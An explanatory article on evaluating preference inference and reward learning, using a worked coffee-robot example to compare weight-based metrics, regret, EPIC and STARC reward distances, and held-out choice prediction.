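# How to evaluate whether a system has correctly inferred what a user wanted

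## What a system infers about a user, and what counts as correct

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from evidence such as choices, corrections, demonstrations or words. People do this with one another all the time. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) gives the example of a friend who goes to see a comedy. Whether we should infer that he likes comedies in general depends on what else was playing and what he has picked before. Machines now do something similar. A social media feed estimates from clicks which posts a user wants, a writing assistant estimates when someone wants a draft, and a robot arm estimates from a shove how the person next to it wants it to move.

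Any of these estimates can be wrong. To check one, an evaluator has to define exactly what the system has inferred and compare it with a standard, and the standard causes most of the difficulty.

### Coffee past a laptop

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had a robot arm carry a cup over a laptop on the way to its goal, and participants pushed the arm off that path.

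In a stripped-down version, the user cares about two measurable properties of a route, its length and the number of seconds the cup spends over the laptop. Researchers call such properties features, and they call the amount a person cares about each one its weight. Fix the weight on length at 1 and write w for the weight on laptop time:

cost = length + w × seconds over the laptop

A reward function assigns each outcome or course of action a number, which is higher the more the user wants it. Here the reward is the negative of the cost. This user's true w is 3, so one second over the laptop is as bad as three extra units of length.

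| Kitchen | Route | Length | Seconds over laptop | Cost at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | C | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | D | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | E | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The user wants B in Kitchen 1 and D in Kitchen 2. Going around the laptop in Kitchen 2 adds seven units of length, but avoiding two seconds of risk is worth only six.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions in each situation. "Take the cheapest route at w = 3" is a policy, and so is "never cross the laptop". Both send the cup along B in Kitchen 1. In Kitchen 2 they produce different routes, and only the cheapest-route policy produces the one the user wants.

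A weighted sum of features is less crude than it looks. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) points out that the features themselves can be arbitrarily complex. A missing feature is a worse problem. If the user also minds the motor's noise near a sleeping child and no feature represents it, no value of w will capture that preference.

### Better options more often, but not always

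The robot has no access to w. It registers what the user does, and it needs some account of how wanting leads to doing. The usual account is that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it, the probability that a person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person goes for the best. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. AI researchers call this Boltzmann rationality and economists call it the multinomial logit model. For choices between two options it goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning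 from Human Feedback* (2023) explains.

With β = 1, the user in Kitchen 1 takes B 70.5 percent of the time, C 26 percent and A 3.5 percent. The robot can use the same formula to infer w from her choice. Suppose it starts out thinking w = 1 and w = 3 are equally likely, and then she picks B. If w were 1, routes A, B and C would cost 6, 7 and 6, so B would be the worst and she would take it only 16 percent of the time. Her choice is about 4.5 times as likely under w = 3, so by Bayes' rule the probability that w = 3 rises from 50 to 82 percent.

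Jeon and colleagues showed that a great deal of human behaviour can be interpreted as a choice among options, once one asks what else the person could have done. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have shown. A push on a robot's arm is a choice among all possible pushes, each of which stands for the route the arm would follow if the push changed its path. Somebody who hits the off switch has preferred a robot that stops there to one that carries on. A sentence such as "stay off the carpet" can stand for the whole set of routes that obey it. However, the list of options is often a guess, and a bad guess can make the inference wrong.

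The formula is still standard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's comparisons of outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the usual practice there as treating β as one fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that human error is not just noise. People fear losses more than they value gains, anchor on irrelevant numbers and respond to the framing of a question. Lowering β only makes the modelled choices more random, so it cannot reproduce errors that always go in the same direction.

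Researchers also disagree about what people judge when they compare two stretches of behaviour. The common assumption is that people add up the reward along each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed instead that people judge how far each stretch falls short of the best available behaviour, and this predicted real people's preferences better. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins. This matters for evaluation because, as *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues, if the noisy-choice formula cannot explain what people do when researchers already know the reward, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour.

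### Five things that pass for a preference

What a person does, what she says, what somebody told her to do, what pleases her and what she would endorse on reflection can all differ from one another. An evaluator can easily measure one of them and report on another.

Economists call what a person does her revealed preference, and *Compass* (2026) traces the design of social media feeds, which learn from clicks, watch time and likes, to that idea. But actions need interpreting. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. A click in those logs shows that somebody opened an article, but not whether they read it. It is also unclear which articles they were choosing from. Readers also arrive through headlines, search and notifications, so the app's logged recommendation lists contained the clicked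 article only 11.29 percent of the time, against 9.13 percent for a date-matched baseline.

The reasons users give for wanting something can differ from what predicts their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make a total of 750 choices between two emails, picking the one they would rather have AI help with, and then rank their reasons. Urgency ranked first but had no correlation with the choices, while the effort of composing the email did (ρ = 0.597). Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which seems too strong because the mean ranks were close (2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, on a scale of four) and the correlations are based on 16 imagined emails. Still, 66 percent of participants mentioned urgency when they looked back on their decisions, and there is little sign of it in their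 choices.

When somebody else sets the goal, a person may be following instructions rather than acting on her own preferences. If a host has asked a visitor to keep coffee away from the laptop, she will push aside a robot arm carrying coffee towards it whether or not she cares about laptops, and her push will look exactly the same in either case.

The same timeline can do well or badly depending on whether one measures time spent, feelings or stated preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown 806 users in February 2023 with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The engagement-ranked tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking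 selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking kept people on the platform for longer.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates revealed preferences from informed ones, meaning what a person would want if she were rational and knew the facts. The user who waves the robot across the laptop, for example, may have forgotten that it holds the only copy of her thesis. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports the way things went when she judges by the preferences she holds at the end. An evaluator can ask her about that, though the answer depends on when the end is, whereas Gabriel's informed preferences are hypothetical and nobody can observe them directly. Gabriel also distinguishes preferences from a person's interests and from what is morally right, and warns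 that well-informed people can want harmful things. Those are reasons to limit what a system does with a correct inference, but they don't make the inference incorrect.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix the preference

The easiest case is a user who never makes mistakes and chooses B every time in Kitchen 1. B beats C when 7 is less than 5 + w, and it beats A when 7 is less than 4 + 2w, so every w above 2 fits her choices perfectly. That includes the true value, 3, but also 300. Seeing her choose D in Kitchen 2 rules out everything above 3.5, which still leaves infinitely many values between 2 and 3.5.

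Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which set out the task of extracting a reward function from observed behaviour. The extreme case is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every route is then equally good, so B counts as optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can ever exclude the possibility that the person is indifferent to everything. The zero reward would fit the data perfectly, but a robot that adopted it could carry the coffee along any route.

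Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every weight or adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the order of the routes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) counts two reward functions as equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every task, and argues that we should ask a system only to identify the right class of equivalent functions. The ambiguity in w matters, because w = 3 and w = 5 rank the routes in Kitchen 2 differently.

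A person's mistakes help show what she wants if the evaluator knows how error-prone she is. For example, occasional slips to C can show that C was a close second. But suppose the evaluator doesn't know how error-prone a user is, and she takes B on 95 percent of trips in Kitchen 1 and C on nearly all the rest. By the formula, she could be a careful person with w = 3 (β = 3) or a careless one with w = 5 (β = 1). In Kitchen 2, the careful person takes D 95 percent of the time, while the careless one takes E 95 percent of the time. To tell them apart using only Kitchen 1, the evaluator would have to count trips along A, which the careful person makes about once in 8,500 trips and the careless one about once in 1,150.

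A second kitchen settles that case, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes one that no number of kitchens can settle. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Reversing every sign in the reward function and pairing it with a planner that always picks the worst option produces a user who loves long trips over laptops but is very bad at getting them. She makes all the same choices as the sensible user, including B and D. The paper argues that preferring the simpler explanation does not rule her out, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Ruling her out requires an assumption about how people work, which behaviour alone can never supply.

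How accurate an inferred reward function must be depends on its use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which reward functions are indistinguishable given observed behaviour under the common choice models, and how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inference fails. A false reward function won't do when the aim is to learn what somebody wants, but Skalse and Abate note that it can be good enough for a system that only has to imitate a skill, provided it helps the system do so.

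Under Brown and colleagues' definition of correctness, a robot is aligned with a human if its policy is optimal under the human's own reward function, even if their values of w differ. A robot with w = 2.5 is aligned in both kitchens, and one with w = 5 is aligned only in Kitchen 1. But to apply the definition, the evaluator needs the human's reward function or something that can stand in for it.

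### Three sources of a standard

One option is to use a simulated user, a program or language model that stands in for a person, and choose its preference directly by setting its w to 3. In the simulated part of their work, Knox and colleagues generated preferences from a reward function of this kind, hid the function while the system learned, and then used it to score the result. The evaluator knows the correct answer exactly and can simulate any number of users, but the test doesn't involve real people. If the simulated user errs according to the same formula that the system inverts, a good score shows that the inversion works but is little evidence that anyone in a real kitchen behaves like the formula. Skalse and Abate point to observable differences between human data and data synthesised under the standard assumptions.

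Another is to recruit real people and tell them what to want. Losey and colleagues "artificially set the true objective", so they showed each of the ten participants in their first study the robot's original path and the desired path before the task began. This design includes the clumsy way real people push a robot, while keeping a known preference to score against. However, it leaves out the participants' own wishes, so it can test whether a person can communicate a target to a robot, but not whether the robot would have found out what that person wanted.

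The remaining source is a person with wishes of her own, like the email writers in the study by Lai and colleagues or the Twitter users in the one by Milli and colleagues. This is the only source that has the actual wishes the system is supposed to infer, but the evaluator has no known correct answer to compare with the system's estimate, because people don't know a numerical value for their own w. The evaluator can collect more choices, statements or ratings, but these are the same sort of evidence that the inference started from, and when they conflict with the system's estimate, either could be wrong. There may also have been no settled preference to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, in which case the evaluator may help create a preference by asking about it.

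Evaluators work around these gaps with five kinds of measures. Comparison with a known preference scores the inferred reward function, or the choices that follow from it, against a preference the evaluator fixed in advance. Prediction of held-out choices tests whether the inferred preference predicts user choices that the evaluator withheld from the system while it learned. Satisfaction ratings record how much users or observers approve of the system, its conduct or its result. Task success measures whether the system met a stated end condition, such as a full cup on the table and a dry laptop, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. With counterfactual queries, evaluators ask what the user would choose, or what the system would do, if the situation were different, for instance if the only way round the laptop were ten units long.

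## Comparing the inferred preference with a known one

An evaluator who knows the user's preference can score either the inferred weights or the route the system picks using them. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures used in human-robot interaction and found that most do one or the other. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same estimates, as the coffee robot example shows.

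### Comparing the weights

The user's weights form a list of numbers, or vector: 1 for length and 3 for laptop time. An estimate is another vector, such as (1, 1.9). Robotics researchers often report the cosine of the angle between the two and call it alignment:

alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

Here w is the true vector and w′ is the estimate. The dot product in the numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A value of 1 means both vectors point the same way. The name is misleading, because a robot can score 0.99 and still pick the wrong route, and then it isn't aligned in Brown and colleagues' sense.

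For the estimate w = 1.9, the cosine is 6.7 / (√4.61 × √10), or 0.987, an angle of 9.3 degrees. For w = 10, the cosine is 0.975, an angle of 12.7 degrees, so 1.9 is the better estimate by this measure.

The other common measure is the mean squared error, which averages (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)² over the features. It also favours 1.9, with an error of 0.605 against 24.5. But it penalises harmless differences, such as doubling every weight. Doubling a perfect estimate to (2, 6) leaves the angle at zero but raises the squared error to 5. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) criticises squared error in the rewards themselves for the same reason.

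The angle doesn't change with the overall scale of the weights, but it depends on the units of each feature. If the evaluator records laptop time in minutes instead of seconds, the true weight becomes 180 and the two estimates become 114 and 600. Both cosines then exceed 0.9999, although the robot takes the same routes. Cosines from different experiments, such as 0.95 and 0.98, therefore can't be compared unless the features are on the same scale.

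A learner usually still considers a range of weight vectors possible, so an evaluator also has to decide how to compare that range with the known vector. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, scale each possible vector to length 1 and average their cosines with the known vector. They reject averaging the vectors first and taking one cosine, because a single well-chosen comparison can make the average point in exactly the right direction while the learner is still very unsure.

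### Comparing the choices

Regret is how much worse, by the user's own preference, the system's choice is than the best available one:

absolute regret = r(T) − r(T′)

T is the best route under the true weights, and T′ is the best route under the estimate. The evaluator scores both with the true weights. In Kitchen 1, the robot with w = 1.9 computes costs of 7.8 for A, 7 for B and 6.9 for C, so it takes C. The user's cost is 8 for C and 7 for B, so the regret is 1. With w = 10, the robot takes B and the regret is 0. In Kitchen 2, however, the robot with w = 1.9 correctly takes D, while the one with w = 10 takes the long way round, for a regret of 1.

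| Estimate | Angle | Squared error | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1.9 | 9.3° | 0.605 | C, regret 1 | D, regret 0 |
| w = 10 | 12.7° | 24.5 | B, regret 0 | E, regret 1 |
| w = 2.5 | 3.4° | 0.125 | B, regret 0 | D, regret 0 |
| w = 3.6 | 2.9° | 0.18 | B, regret 0 | E, regret 1 |

The last two rows show that even the two weight measures can rank estimates differently. The estimate 3.6 is closer in angle and 2.5 is closer in squared error, but only 2.5 leads to the right choice in both kitchens. An error of any size leads to a wrong choice only if it crosses one of the thresholds, 2 in Kitchen 1 or 3.5 in Kitchen 2.

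Absolute regret is in the units of the reward function, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. Relative reward divides r(T′) by r(T), and relative regret is 1 minus that ratio. When rewards are negative, as here, researchers invert the ratio. The robot that takes C in Kitchen 1 then has a relative reward of 7/8 and a relative regret of 0.125. But if every route began with the same 20-unit corridor, the same mistake would give a relative reward of 27/28 and a relative regret of only 0.036.

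Dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst options avoids this. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) normalises regret this way because some choices have lower stakes than others. In Kitchen 1, w = 1.9 has a normalised regret of 1/3. In Kitchen 2, w = 10 picks the worse of two routes, so its normalised regret is 1.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders such measures from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the estimate lead to the best action, and the strongest requires it to match the full reward function. Regret is at the weak end, but it is adequate if the robot will only work in the kitchens where the evaluator tested it.

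### Two curved paths and two theorems

Wilde and Alonso-Mora found the same reversal in a less contrived setting. Their simulated robot drives along smooth curves, and its user cares equally about path length and jerk (how abruptly the motion changes), so her weights are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4), so they miss by the same amount in opposite directions. The robot plans a path to one goal and then to another.

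| | User's own weights | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Goal 1: reward | −5.84 | −5.92 | −6.36 |
| Goal 1: relative reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Goal 1: absolute regret | 0 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Goal 2: reward | −3.39 | −3.56 | −3.39 |
| Goal 2: relative reward | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Goal 2: absolute regret | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

Two entries here differ from the published table. The original gives B a relative reward of 0.1 for the second goal, but B's path earns the same reward as the user's best path, so the ratio has to be 1. It also lists a squared error of 0.01 for the user's own weights, which must be 0. Neither mistake affects the argument, because the weight measures still cannot distinguish A from B, and regret is still lower for A on the first goal and for B on the second.

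Wilde and Alonso-Mora then prove, in their first theorem, that the difference in reward between the user's best route and the robot's choice is unbounded for any cosine below 1, however close. The same holds for squared error.

With a weighted sum of features, regret is at most the sum, over all features, of the error in each weight times the difference in that feature between the two routes. Regret can therefore grow without limit only if the features can. An estimate of 3.01 is almost perfect, but if one route keeps the cup over the laptop for 10,000 seconds and the other never carries it there, regret can reach nearly 100 units. If the features are bounded, small weight errors guarantee small regret. *Internal Pluralism* proves such a bound for its own model, in which regret is at most 2ε if the absolute weight errors add up to at most ε.

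The 100 units are also a modest loss, since the better route already carries a penalty of 30,000. The theorem shows that an evaluator cannot determine regret from an angle, but it doesn't show that a good angle usually comes with a bad route.

The second theorem, about moving from one problem to another, seems more worrying. A high relative reward in the training problem doesn't guarantee any positive lower bound on the relative reward in a test problem. For example, the coffee robot's estimate of w = 300 is perfect in Kitchen 1. But in a kitchen where the direct route is three units long and spends two seconds over the laptop, the same robot would accept a detour of 602 units to avoid the laptop. The user's cost for the direct route is 9, so the relative reward is 9/602, or about 0.015.

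### How often the measures disagree

Worst cases don't show an evaluator what to expect in typical use, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also simulated three tasks: a mobile robot navigating near people (three features), a car driving near another vehicle (four features), and a robot arm serving drinks (eight features). The drink-serving features cover the choice of drink and how the arm moves around a plate and a stove.

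For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors, picked some to represent users, and treated all 100 as estimates a learner might have produced, without running a learning algorithm. Over 40 repetitions this gave 1,000 pairings of a user with a planning problem. For each pairing they calculated how strongly the cosine correlated with relative reward, and how strongly relative reward in a training problem correlated with relative reward in test problems. Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures only how similarly the two quantities rank the estimates.

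| Task | Cosine and relative reward: Pearson | Spearman | Training and test reward: Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These are averages, and individual results varied widely. For individual pairings in the driving task, the Pearson correlation between cosine and relative reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some problems the relationship was nearly linear. In others, almost any estimate with a cosine above 0.5 led to near-optimal behaviour, so the cosine understated the robot's performance. In some navigation problems, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the relative reward, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora normalised for each plot.

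Performance in training predicted performance in the test better than the cosine did in two of the three tasks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the link between training and test as weak for both navigation and driving, but this understates the driving result. The mean rank correlation for driving was 0.76 and the median was 0.83, so the estimate that did better in training usually did better in the test too. However, some of the driving problems were so easy that nearly every estimate did well for most users, so those problems can't be used to detect a bad inference.

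The main weakness of the experiment is that it used random estimates. A working learner produces estimates that cluster around some answer, ideally the right one, and the correlations could be higher or lower among clustered estimates. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also note that their problems were relatively simple and that they did not study how much the issue affects published results.

Learning runs suggest that the choice of measure can matter. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) simulated 71 different driving preferences over ten features and had each simulated user answer 20 questions with a slider. With one method of choosing the questions, the cosine reached only 0.76, an angle of about 40 degrees, while the relative reward reached 1 to the reported precision. The robot had learned to drive as the users wanted without learning their weights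 accurately.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) tested a new method with ten simulated users, and the size of the improvement depended on the measure. Compared with the best rival, the method cut the difference in reward by 84 percent in a grid world and 97 percent on street maps. Policy accuracy rose by only five percentage points in the grid world and one point on the street maps, where it had little room to improve because it was already 90 percent before any learning.

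Which method performs better can also depend on the measure. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a known reward to a learner, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they could not see. The learner either summarised what it believed or picked the statement that would best correct the person's picture of what it already knew. Corrective statements led to a higher final cosine than summaries did, but they did not help participants remove more regret in their own rounds. The two measures may disagree partly because the final cosine also reflects what the co-teacher taught.

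### EPIC: comparing reward functions directly

To calculate regret, the evaluator has to find the best behaviour under the inferred reward. This is easy with three routes, but in a long task it can mean training a policy from scratch, which is slow and can fail for reasons unrelated to the inference. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives this as a reason to check instead whether the learned and true reward functions rank a large, varied set of behaviours in the same order. In Kitchen 1, w = 10 ranks all three routes correctly and w = 1.9 swaps B and C.

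Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that requires no policy. It applies to functions that assign a reward to each step, where R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The evaluator compares two such functions over many transitions.

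Comparing two reward functions starts with removing the differences that cannot change the best policy. For example, a designer might give a robot a small bonus for each move towards the table and take it back for each move away. Over a whole trip, the bonuses cancel except for an amount that depends on where the trip starts and ends, so the best route stays the same. Researchers call this potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives every state a number and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping can assign very different rewards to the same step.

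EPIC removes the shaping by replacing R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. Raising Φ(s′) by 5 raises the first term by 5γ and lowers the second by 5γ, so the changes cancel. Raising Φ(s) by 5 lowers the first term by 5 and raises the third by 5, which also cancel. The last term removes any constant added to every reward.

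Next, the evaluator draws transitions from a chosen source, the coverage distribution, and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up functions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they are exact opposites and about 0.71 if they are unrelated. It is based on a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every reward doesn't change it.

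The second step is easy to try by hand in the kitchens. All the routes in a kitchen start and end in the same place, so without discounting, any shaping adds the same amount to each route's total. We can therefore correlate the totals for whole routes, a simpler version that Gleave and colleagues use as a baseline. In Kitchen 1, the distance from the true reward is 0.22 for w = 1.9 and 0.08 for w = 10. Kitchen 2 has only two routes, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1, and the distance is 0 for w = 1.9 and 1 for w = 10. The result still depends on which behaviour the evaluator includes.

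EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that don't show up as regret in a single environment. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions for a small grid with a cliff along one side. If the robot never slips, both have the same best policy. If it sometimes slips, the best policy under one of them takes a safer path further from the edge. Regret in the non-slippery grid is zero, but the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

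A maze experiment also tested whether the distance predicts how well a newly trained policy will do. Two learned reward functions were at distances of 0.026 and 0.057 from the true one, and policies trained on them had average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two others were at 0.40 and 0.89, and their policies had average returns of −27 and −31. This is good evidence, but it comes from a handful of reward functions in one kind of maze.

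The same experiment included a reward function designed to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and expert movement almost never does, so the distance was 0.017 with random coverage and 0.00005 with expert coverage. A policy trained on this reward scored −30. Only a mixture of random and expert movement revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.40.

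The theorem behind EPIC has the same dependence built in. It bounds regret by

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward function and K grows when the coverage distribution under-represents transitions that the best policies use. If it leaves any of them out altogether, there is no bound. Even with uniform coverage, a grid with nine states and four actions allows K to be as high as 324, and with γ = 0.99 the multiplier in front of ‖R‖D is then more than 500,000. So a distance of zero is informative, but for a merely small one the maze results are more reassuring than the theorem.

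Good coverage is hard to get in practice. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions if the robot can jump anywhere, but fewer than 400 if it can move only to neighbouring cells. The averages in EPIC's first step use transitions outside that smaller set, where the reward may be unknown or undefined. They propose a variant of the distance that is less sensitive to these gaps.

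### What STARC adds

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) identify another harmless difference that EPIC does not remove. Suppose a sharp turn spills the coffee one time in ten. One reward function subtracts 10 for every spill, and another subtracts 1 for every sharp turn. Both subtract the same amount on average, so they rank all policies identically, yet the EPIC distance between them can be above zero. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances remove both this difference and shaping, divide each reward function by its size, and measure how far apart the results are.

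The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. This standard is demanding: the estimate w = 2.5 leads to the right route in both kitchens but would still have a positive distance, because it puts some policies that choose routes at random in the wrong order. Under the user's weights, a robot that took A 30 percent of the time and B otherwise would be slightly better than one that always took C, but under the estimate it would be slightly worse.

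STARC distances also come with guarantees in both directions. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the true reward function. If the inferred reward function ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. The loss is measured against everything that was at stake between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound uses the size of the reward function instead, which can be enormous even where all the available policies earn nearly the same. The second guarantee is that a large STARC distance always means real trouble somewhere: there is some pair of policies for which trusting the inferred reward causes a loss in proportion to the distance. EPIC has no such lower bound.

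The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions and an environment in which every state is reachable. The distance also depends on how a particular environment responds to actions, so a result for one kitchen provides no guarantee in another unless the evaluator recalculates it there. Skalse and colleagues do not think this is a serious limitation, because sampling from the new environment is enough. EPIC does not depend on those responses, which is an advantage when nobody knows where the robot will be used. The theorem establishes only that some U exists, so an evaluator has to calculate U before converting a distance of 0.1 into a maximum loss.

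In 49,152 pairs of reward functions for small random environments, a standard STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot-arm task, distances estimated from samples ranked several reward functions correctly but were badly wrong in size. The estimate was 0.90 for a pair that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues note that the best STARC versions require an estimate of how much reward a policy will earn from each state, which can take about as much computation as the policy training these distances were meant to avoid.

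*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) disputes the assumption, which reward-quality measures tend to share, that any departure from the true reward does harm. It argues that different errors affect training in different ways. This matters to someone who wants a good policy, but a beneficial error still counts as an error when evaluating whether a system understood the user.

### When there is nothing to compare with

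Every measure so far requires the true preference, which real users with wishes of their own cannot supply. Gleave and colleagues say that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. When Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues moved from simulated drivers to 32 real participants, they had to drop the cosine and the relative reward, and used the log-likelihood of held-out answers and participants' ratings of the final result instead. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* adds that if people only reveal which of two things they prefer, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists beyond that ordering.

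Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial workaround. An evaluator can train several reward models with different methods or data, measure the distances between them, and put more trust in a large cluster of similar models. But methods that share a mistaken assumption will also agree. If they all treat a careless user as careful, they may infer the same wrong weights.

Known preferences work well for comparing learning algorithms, which is the usual defence of using them. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues could run each method 284 times on identical simulated users and measure exactly how far each estimate was from the truth after every question, which a study with real people could not do. Distance measures can also guide the learning itself, without a known true preference. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), the robot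 measures the distance between the remaining candidate reward functions, using EPIC among other measures, and stops asking questions that only separate candidates with the same consequences.

Simulated users may not make errors the way people do, though, and an algorithm that performs best with them can also be unpleasant to teach. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving through Interaction* that a robot which picks the most informative questions ends up showing poor behaviour just as its estimate becomes accurate, because the options that best reduce its remaining uncertainty are ones the user doesn't much like. The user therefore sees no progress even though the cosine keeps rising.

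## Predicting choices the system has not seen

The closest thing to an answer key for a person's own wishes is a set of her choices that the evaluator withholds from the system while it learns.

### Scoring a prediction

Accuracy is the share of held-out choices that the system predicts correctly. For choices between two options, it is the share of pairs in which the inferred reward function scores the chosen option higher. Accuracy does not measure how confident the system was.

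Log-likelihood takes confidence into account. The system gives every option a probability, and the evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the probability for the option the person picked. Researchers usually average these logarithms and reverse the sign to get the log loss, where lower is better. A system that treats two options as equally likely has a loss of 0.69, while one that is nearly certain of the wrong option has a much higher loss.

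In the table, the coffee robot's user has w = 3 and β = 1. Each estimate of w goes into the same choice formula with the same β, and the numbers are long-run averages.

| Estimate | Kitchen 1: accuracy | Kitchen 1: log loss | Kitchen 2: accuracy | Kitchen 2: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1.9 | 26% | 0.94 | 73% | 0.90 |
| w = 2.5 | 71% | 0.75 | 73% | 0.66 |
| w = 3 (true) | 71% | 0.71 | 73% | 0.58 |
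| w = 10 | 71% | 2.67 | 27% | 9.50 |
| Equal chances | 33% | 1.10 | 50% | 0.69 |

In Kitchen 2, w = 1.9 gives the same accuracy as the true value, but a worse log loss than assigning every option an equal probability. With w = 1.9, the user would take D on 96 percent of trips, but she actually takes E on 27 percent. In Kitchen 1, w = 10 also gives the same accuracy as the true value, and the problem shows only in its log loss.

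Log loss doesn't always reveal a wrong inference about the user. If an evaluator mistakes the careful user (w = 3, β = 3) for the careless one (w = 5, β = 1), the average loss in Kitchen 1 rises by only about 0.0005 per trip, but the system will predict the wrong route in Kitchen 2.

Rank agreement is useful when the person has ranked several options. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of options that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, subtracts the pairs they rank in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. In Kitchen 1, the reward function with w = 1.9 orders two pairs correctly and swaps B and C, so tau is 1/3.

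### The noise ceiling

No system can correctly predict the user's route in Kitchen 1 more than 71 percent of the time, because she takes her favourite route on only 71 percent of trips. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Researchers usually estimate it for real people by asking them the same questions twice and counting how often their answers agree, although this agreement rate is not itself the ceiling.

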